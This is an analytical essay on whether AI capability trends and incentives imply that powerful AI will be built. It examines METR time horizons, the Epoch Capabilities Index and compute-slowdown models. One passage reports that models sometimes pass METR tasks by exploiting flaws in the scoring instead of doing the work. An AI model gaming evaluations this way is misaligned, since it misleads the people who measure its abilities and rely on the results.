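# Do incentives and capability trends together imply that powerful AI will be built?

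## The argument and its terms

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), and many arguments that it endangers humanity, assume that people will build systems much more capable than today's. People usually support this assumption with two kinds of evidence. The first is how fast AI has improved. Dario Amodei, who runs the major AI company Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went in only four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The second is motive, since companies expect enormous profits and governments expect military advantage. It is less clear whether the way AI has improved already shows that people will build powerful AI, or whether the argument needs a further claim about what people want.

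In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy, a newcomer to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, asked whether people can't simply decide not to build such systems. The first person to reply agreed that in theory people could decide this together, then turned to whether they probably will. That seems the right question to discuss. No law of physics forces anyone to train a model, so the claim that somebody will is a forecast about behaviour. Technological determinism is the view that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and form whatever people choose, whereas the argument from incentives depends on people's choices and predicts what they will be.

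### Terms

Powerful AI means AI that outperforms people in fields that confer real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or hacking. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses a similar definition, under which AI must outperform the best humans at some set of such tasks. A group of smaller systems working together also counts if it can more or less fully automate those tasks.

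The threshold for powerful AI is deliberately lower than those for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines AGI as surpassing humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, and superintelligence as surpassing them vastly. A system that designed weapons better than any engineer but could not run a household budget would be powerful AI without being AGI. So showing that AGI is far off would not show that powerful AI is too. Carlsmith concedes that his threshold is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change as technology and society do.

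An actor's incentive to do something is the gain minus the loss it expects for itself. Because the incentive depends on what the actor expects, a mistake can create one. A company that underestimates a danger has a stronger incentive to go ahead than one that sees the danger clearly. The definition excludes losses that fall on others.

People can also have an incentive to make something that they don't want as such. In Carlsmith's example, people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, so manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Dung argues similarly that nobody has to set out to build an AI system able to overpower humanity, because trying to build the most capable system possible may have the same result.

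A capability trend is a series of measured AI performance over time that fits a regular curve. Extrapolation extends such a curve beyond the data, on the assumption that whatever produced it will continue. An old example shows how this can go wrong. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists several early predictions, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of 1996 that runaway machine intelligence would arrive by 2021. Yudkowsky had extrapolated the growth of computing hardware, and by the time Chalmers wrote he no longer endorsed the estimate. Chalmers's own objection was that software was the bottleneck, so that even a perfectly reliable hardware curve was a poor guide to the date. (Hardware growth is not a capability trend in the sense above. It measures what goes into AI, and a capability trend measures what comes out.)

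Saying that powerful AI is "coming" also blurs the differences between being able to build a system, having a reason to build it, building it, and deploying it (putting it to use). According to Chalmers, someone who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Capacity alone is not enough, so *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists as a separate requirement that people do not deliberately slow AI once they see where it is heading. The paper points out that people leave some feasible technologies uninvented and some invented ones unused. It mentions bans on facial recognition, which stop the use of something that engineers have already built. If a developer trained a powerful AI and locked it away, the forecast that powerful AI will be built would still have come true, even though the system was never deployed.

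### Two forms of the argument

In the two-step form of the argument, trends show that powerful AI is feasible, and incentives then show that people will build it. Dung (2024) starts with these two steps in arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His first premise is that by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of disempowering it. His second is that if humanity is able to do this by 2100, such AI will exist by 2100. AI capable of disempowering humanity would be powerful, so the two premises also make a case that people will build powerful AI.

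Dung uses "capable" to mean that humanity will build the AI if it tries. Since humanity is not a single agent, he defines trying as key actors, such as states and companies, putting enough effort into building the AI and little enough into stopping it. The first premise can therefore be true even if no one makes the effort. The second premise has to establish that key actors will make the effort, and also that opposition will be weak enough, which is a separate claim that needs different evidence.

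Dung relies on trends to argue that powerful AI is feasible. Language models have improved on almost every interesting benchmark as developers made them larger, and Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework projects that the computing available for the largest training runs will grow about ten billion times between 2025 and 2100. He gives two reasons to think that AI will be built once it is feasible. First, companies and states expect large financial and military gains from it and have already invested enormous sums. Second, once one actor can build such a system, many others soon can, because algorithms are hard to keep secret and computing gets cheaper. The more actors there are, the likelier it is that a reckless or ignorant one goes ahead.

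Chalmers had addressed the same gap fourteen years earlier by arguing only that human-level AI would arrive "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include disasters and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters at all. He also held that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude defeaters, so one has to argue about them on other grounds.

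Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offer such grounds by citing strong military and business incentives and competitive pressure to build powerful AI first. They expect refusal to be "local and temporary" because no global organisation can enforce a permanent moratorium. This is a short version of the second step of the two-step argument, and it does not use a capability trend.

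The one-step form of the argument has no separate premise about motives, because the capability trend already reflects them. Every point on a capability curve is there because somebody bought chips, hired researchers and decided to train another model. Anyone who extends the curve therefore assumes that people will keep acting on their incentives to do these things. If a cathedral tower has risen four metres a year for twenty years, a forecaster who gives it five more years to reach a hundred metres is predicting both that the masons can build that high and that the town will keep paying them. She doesn't need a separate premise about the town's piety, but her forecast depends on the town's finances. If the money runs out, she can't claim that the trend was sound, because continued funding was part of what she predicted.

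If investors lost patience with AI, the two-step form's claim that people will try to build powerful AI would weaken. Its claim of feasibility could survive, since that concerns only what would happen if people tried. In the one-step form, the extrapolation itself would fail.

The two steps overlap, however, because the step meant to cover only ability also depends partly on willingness to pay. Cotra's projection combines cheaper computing with larger budgets, which grow because the economy grows and AI becomes a more important part of it.

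*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, present AGI as something history brings about, when they should present it as the result of a series of choices people make. This is a fair criticism of the essays' tone. But one of the sentences it quotes from Altman describes the road ahead as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", so he does at least include human will among the things needed.

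### The four premises

In full, the argument has four premises. Its two forms differ over whether the second premise needs separate evidence or follows from the trend.

1. Measured AI capability has risen at a regular rate. A critic denies that the measurements are sound, or that the curve through them is as regular as it looks.
2. The rate will hold, because people have strong reasons to keep supplying money, chips and research. A critic denies that those reasons will stay strong enough as the bills grow, or that the supplies will keep buying progress at the same rate.
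3. At that rate the trend reaches powerful AI. A critic can grant the rate and still deny that better scores ever add up to outperforming people at science or strategy.
4. Nobody who wants to stop it will be able to. A critic thinks that governments, the public or the developers themselves can hold development back if they choose to.

Conclusion: people will build powerful AI.

Of Chalmers's two motivational defeaters, disinclination, where the people who could build the system no longer want to, would make premise 2 false, and active prevention, where someone else stops them, would make premise 4 false. A nuclear war that wrecked the world economy would also falsify the conclusion. Dung concedes that the same is true of his own conclusion, and says readers should lower their confidence in it according to how likely they think such a disruption is.

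The conclusion as stated has no date, and how hard it is to defend depends on the date chosen. Dung's deadline is 2100 and Carlsmith's is 2070. A "local and temporary" refusal, such as a ten-year halt, could falsify a forecast for 2030 while barely affecting one for 2100. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) identify three questions that divide people who expect AGI to transform society from people who doubt it: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what trajectory technological development follows, and what time frame is appropriate. They conclude that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about how technological change works in general. That fits premises 2 and 4 well, but premise 1 less well, since a measurement can be wrong.

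### What depends on the answer

Arguments that AI threatens humanity need to get from the claim that powerful AI is feasible to the claim that it will be built. Carlsmith sets out six premises leading to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The first is that it becomes possible and financially feasible to build powerful systems that also plan and understand their strategic situation. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. He never makes it an explicit premise that people will act on these incentives, but he implies it by the fourth premise, where he discusses what "deployed" systems will do. He also assumes that there are strong incentives to automate powerful capabilities in general, and argues only the narrower question of whether the systems will be planning agents. Dung's last three premises, about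 how such AI would turn out and what it would do, apply only if someone builds it.

The answer also affects what people think is worth attempting. One person who replied to Amy doubted that well-monitored and enforced rules would come in time, and so placed more hope in plans where AI "goes well" than in plans where nobody builds it. Amodei's essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable", and Quartz read its thesis as being that the prize is too tempting for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings. Someone who thinks powerful AI is certain to arrive will naturally spend most of their effort on such remedies.

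Legislators have reasoned in a similar way. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted by theme about fifteen hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that inevitability was one of three recurring ideas. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

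Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat slowing AI as unfeasible. Sorting statements by theme can show that the belief and the reluctance to slow AI occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Blumenthal also gave a reason based on incentives, which was that AI is like a gold rush where everybody wants the gold and hardly anybody enforces the law. This is an odd reason for a legislator to give, since Congress has some say in how many law enforcers there are.

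Leach also points out a contradiction in the industry witnesses' testimony. They described AI as unstoppable, but also as fragile enough that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. If the warning about regulation is right, premise 4 is somewhat doubtful.

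## What capability trends measure and how far they can be extended

The most commonly cited measurements for premise 1 (the regular rise) and premise 3 (that the rise reaches powerful AI) come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

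### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why it counts in human time. AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, fail more often at stringing the steps together than at any single step, so longer tasks tend to be harder for them.

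METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks so that it can measure how long they take people. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

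In its current procedure, METR then runs each model six times on every task. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes a version with about eight runs in *METR Time Horizons*. Sometimes a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. If a model cheats often, its horizon depends heavily on whether the reviewers count those runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out.

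From the results METR fits a curve for each model. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β so that the curve matches the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the more steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

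Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours.

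Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. Opus 4.6's chance of success on 12-hour tasks is about 50% overall, but it can vary from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours and found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

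### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single suite of tasks stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. The index can't simply average the scores, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

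Epoch borrows a statistical method from educational testing. Each AI model gets an ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness. The predicted score depends on how far the ability exceeds the difficulty, and the steepness sets how sharply the score changes with that gap. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two AI models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. An old benchmark on which every new model scores nearly 100% is little help in estimating the new models' abilities, but it is still useful for estimating those of older models. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points.

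Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as reported by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is very close to one of METR's figures, 131 days. But the rule was derived from models that METR measured, which explains some of the agreement.

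Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not how much better. One degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter" anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that five ECI points, or one doubling of a time horizon, is always the same amount of "more capable". If Lewis is right, charts can't be used to determine whether AI is accelerating. A forecaster can still extend a regular trend on an arbitrary scale, but only to predict the next scores.

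### How regular the rise has been

METR (2026) gives three doubling times for the horizon, depending on which models the trend line is fitted to: 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Horizons have risen throughout, but the rise has sped up, so premise 1 describes each period better than it describes the whole.

The figures also depend on the tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It prefers the new suite, but its method doesn't determine which suite is right.

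An independent check suggests that the doubling time is nevertheless the most robust part of the result. METR treats the human times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for error in them and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, which shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and therefore the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks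 to more skilled people, but this can't be tested with the public data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different irregularity in METR's curve. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of its human time. Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

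Models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of their rise in those years took little improvement in underlying ability. Growth didn't slow after they left that stretch, so on Fithian's scale their underlying ability may have improved faster in the later period than in the earlier one. This counts against the idea of one steady rate, and also against the idea that the trend was an artefact of easy tasks.

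### A worked example

Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, meaning it completes tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time. For the horizon to reach a working month, or 167 hours, it would have to double about 3.8 times. The projected date depends on which of METR's doubling times one uses.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Days for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
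| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 | February 2028 |

So the choice of window alone moves the date by more than a year. All three fits also predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had made recent horizons too long. The 12-hour figure is from after the correction. Lower recent values flatten the trend line, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer than those in the table.

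The starting point is uncertain too. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With the 88.6-day doubling time, the projected date is June 2026 if we start from 66 hours and April 2027 if we start from 5. David Rein of METR warned readers of the chart: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

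*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

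Astra, which came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, allows a rough test of the three fits. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, the fit since 2024 predicts about 62 hours for Astra's release date, the fit since 2023 about 37, and the fit since 2019 about 25. Astra's horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, so the fit since 2023 comes closest. The test can't rule out the other two, because Astra was measured on a new set of tasks and horizons might be off by a factor of 2.3, which covers all three predictions. If horizons double every 3.6 months from Astra's in September, they will reach a working month in about April 2027.

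The long-run rate has already misled at least one expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who works at METR, notes that the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Within weeks of making forecasts based on that pace, the forecaster thought they were much too conservative.

None of these fits can show how long the rise will last. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves for the models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It didn't adopt an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data would probably fit an exponential just as well if the ceiling were only a few doublings away.

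### What the test tasks leave out

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the task suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's chart has since carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

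Estimates of how long tasks take people are also least precise at the lengths the newest models have reached. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. The November update contains much longer tasks, which let METR place stronger models on its chart, but Faisal reports that the human times for these tasks are also mostly estimates.

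Time horizons also depend on the success rate required. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, both on METR's older suite. The first is almost eleven times the second, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons grow at the same pace, models will complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time ten to twenty-two months after they first complete them 50% of the time, depending on the doubling time. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

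How much this matters depends on the work. Someone searching for a new drug can tolerate many failures if an inexpensive laboratory test exposes them, while someone planning a military campaign usually gets one attempt. Powerful AI as defined here could include systems that outperform people at the first kind of work but are very bad at the second.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear criterion for success, and they require no knowledge of a project's history. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, but an employee who knows the code might do the same work much faster. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

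The trend seems to extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and reported similar exponential trends with very different horizons. The data for these domains were weaker, however. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the horizon in negotiation cannot be inferred from a 12-hour horizon in programming.

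Judgement is harder to test, but METR began to do so in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

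That result bears on premise 3 because strategy and much of science consist of work that a program can't grade. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The measured trend is therefore steepest on the tasks that are easiest to train on and measure. Progress on other tasks may come later or may be permanently slower, and there are too few judgement tasks to tell which yet.

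### Models the public has not seen

METR's chart contains only public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Developers have stronger models in-house before they release them. A constant six-month delay before release would shift the public trend six months later without changing its slope, but if delays get longer, the public trend rises more slowly than the trend that includes unreleased models.

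From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic with access to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

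An earlier estimate, in the document released with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, and METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks these models rule out the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks somebody looking only at public models could still make that argument.

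Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much". METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. It also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with rivals. A company can double its pace by catching up without the world's best model improving any faster.

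### Which height amounts to powerful AI

Even a perfectly regular trend line might not help with premise 3. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, accepts that a line that has been steady for many years often stays steady for another year or two. But it objects that nobody knows what will have happened in the world when the line reaches a given height.

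Its example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity falls smoothly as developers enlarge their models, but nobody could have worked out how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess without building it and testing it. Similarly, no theory connects a horizon of 167 hours, or of 2,000, with outperforming people at science or strategy. The worked example can give a date for a horizon of one working month because a working month can be converted into hours, but powerful AI isn't defined in hours.

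One way to avoid inferring progress in AI research from other kinds of tasks is to measure the research work itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, on their own, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was uneven across types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

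OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the models as the models improved, so the tasks in October may not be as hard as those in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people must correct.

Naam uses the same kind of data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time at real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted these figures in the models' favour to account for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

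A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only cause a delay of about five doublings, or fifteen months at the 88.6-day rate. A widening gap would be more serious for premise 3, because it would mean that performance on real work follows a separate, slower trend.

OpenAI's four percentages suggest that growth could be fast at one level of reliability and slow at another. Fitting METR's type of curve to them, with each range of task lengths at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks that rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to about 16. Agents would have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. This is only a sketch, since three of these four horizons are below two hours, where the percentages provide no direct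 evidence. But it suggests that someone who needs 80% reliability and someone content with 50% could look at the same seven months and disagree about whether the trend carries over to real work.

METR has also tried a measure on which at least some values are easy to interpret. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the expert achieves more on larger ones. If the horizon exceeded every budget a research group could have, AI would outperform people at that research, at least per dollar.

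METR measured expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which METR estimated would cost roughly $2,500. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the contest is one narrow task scored by training time.

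These measures narrow the gap that the objection points to, especially for AI research, but they don't provide a threshold for strategy or for science in general. How much that weakens premise 3 depends on whether the forecast has a date. Someone who predicts powerful AI by 2028 needs to know roughly how high the threshold is, and nobody does. It could just as easily be lower than people expect as higher. Someone who sets no date only needs to assume that the trend line keeps rising and that the threshold lies somewhere on it. The judgement tasks cast doubt on the second assumption, because a model could go from week-long to year-long programming tasks and still design evaluations that nobody at METR wants to use.

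## Whether a trend already includes the motive to continue it

Premise 2, that the rate will hold, depends on people continuing to pay for progress. METR's chart doesn't show this spending because it plots horizons only against release dates. Breaking the trend down into its inputs, computing power (compute) and better algorithms, shows how much its continuation depends on what people do.

### What the trend is made of

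Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a developer with the same chips has three times the effective compute. Computing power grows because developers spend more and each dollar buys more of it.

Suppose that compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, of which a factor of 1.4 comes from cheaper chips, and that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year. Spending then grows by a factor of 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6, and effective compute by 5 × 3 = 15. The assumed rates are close to published estimates. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 each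 year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

Now suppose that spending stops growing. Developers still pay as much each year as they did the year before, and they still benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Effective compute then grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year. Because a straight line on METR's chart means steady doubling, the fair comparison is between logarithms:

log 4.2 / log 15 = 0.53

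The line rises at 53% of its former slope, so the doubling time lengthens from 131 days to about 247. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the new slope is 60% of the old one, a similar result.

On these numbers, growth in spending accounts for nearly half the slope. A company that wants powerful AI as much next year as it does this year might spend the same amount again, but progress would then be only about half as fast. To keep the old rate, developers' expected gains must keep growing fast enough to justify spending that more than triples every year. Premise 2 therefore requires incentives to keep growing, not just to be strong.

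### Models of a slowdown

The 53% is probably too high, because it lets algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to spending. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and experiments use compute too. Whitfill and colleagues include this in a model with two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the algorithmic gain A:

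Y = F(A × C)

The second gives the speed at which algorithms improve, where E is the compute that goes into experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means extra experiments help more, while β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If E stays constant, A's growth rate falls towards zero as the easy ideas run out, but if E grows exponentially, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. So if developers split their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, faster growth in total compute makes both A and C grow faster. Horizons and compute both grew at fairly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that F is a power law and therefore that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's.

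In the example above, a spending freeze cuts compute growth from 5x to 1.4x per year, which is 21% of the former rate on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumption | Speed compared with the old trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing 3.6 times a year | 100% | 131 days |
| Spending is flat and algorithms keep their pace | 53% | 247 days |
| Spending is flat and algorithms depend on compute for experiments | 21% | 626 days |

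Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month would take about 16 months at the fastest of these rates and six and a half years at the slowest.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and this held fairly well over four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but they don't treat the evidence as decisive. If the flattening is real, they project that a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

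That projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its computing budget, which roughly follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. It delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years. These dates are outdated because they start from the seven-month doubling time that held from 2019 to 2025. If models reach a one-month horizon in 2027, a slowdown that begins in 2028 won't delay it. But the slowdown would still delay later milestones, and the most distant ones would be delayed the most. So the higher the threshold for powerful AI turns out to be, the more the argument depends on premise 2.

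Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, seeks to explain spending on AI. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more investment. Users of the model can also make the returns uncertain, which Epoch expects to weaken the incentive to invest.

But the investor in *GATE* is a benevolent planner who always maximises the consumption of a typical household, and who has no rivals to fear or shareholders who might panic. The model can therefore show how much investment would be worthwhile under given assumptions, but it doesn't forecast what companies and states will do.

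Both models produce forecasts that hold only if a stated condition is met. Whitfill and colleagues published a web tool that turns a user's assumed path for future compute into a projected path for time horizons. Extending METR's trend line amounts to entering compute's past growth rate into this tool. Some forecasters state this kind of condition explicitly. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made his forecast of a "posthuman" future conditional on current technological trends continuing, which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

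### Why the line might hold anyway

The one-step form can survive this objection if its condition is safe to assume. A defender can point out that the inputs aren't independent. When one becomes scarce, developers have a reason to find a substitute, so the overall trend may be steadier than any of its parts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because developers would invest more in algorithms. It also noted that newer models such as o1 and o3 had begun to use more compute while answering, which gave developers another way to improve performance by spending more money.

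The trend has also continued since 2019 despite a pandemic, a chip shortage, a slump in technology shares and a series of American restrictions on selling chips to China. A forecaster who waited to see how each of these turned out before extrapolating the trend would have done worse than one who ignored them all.

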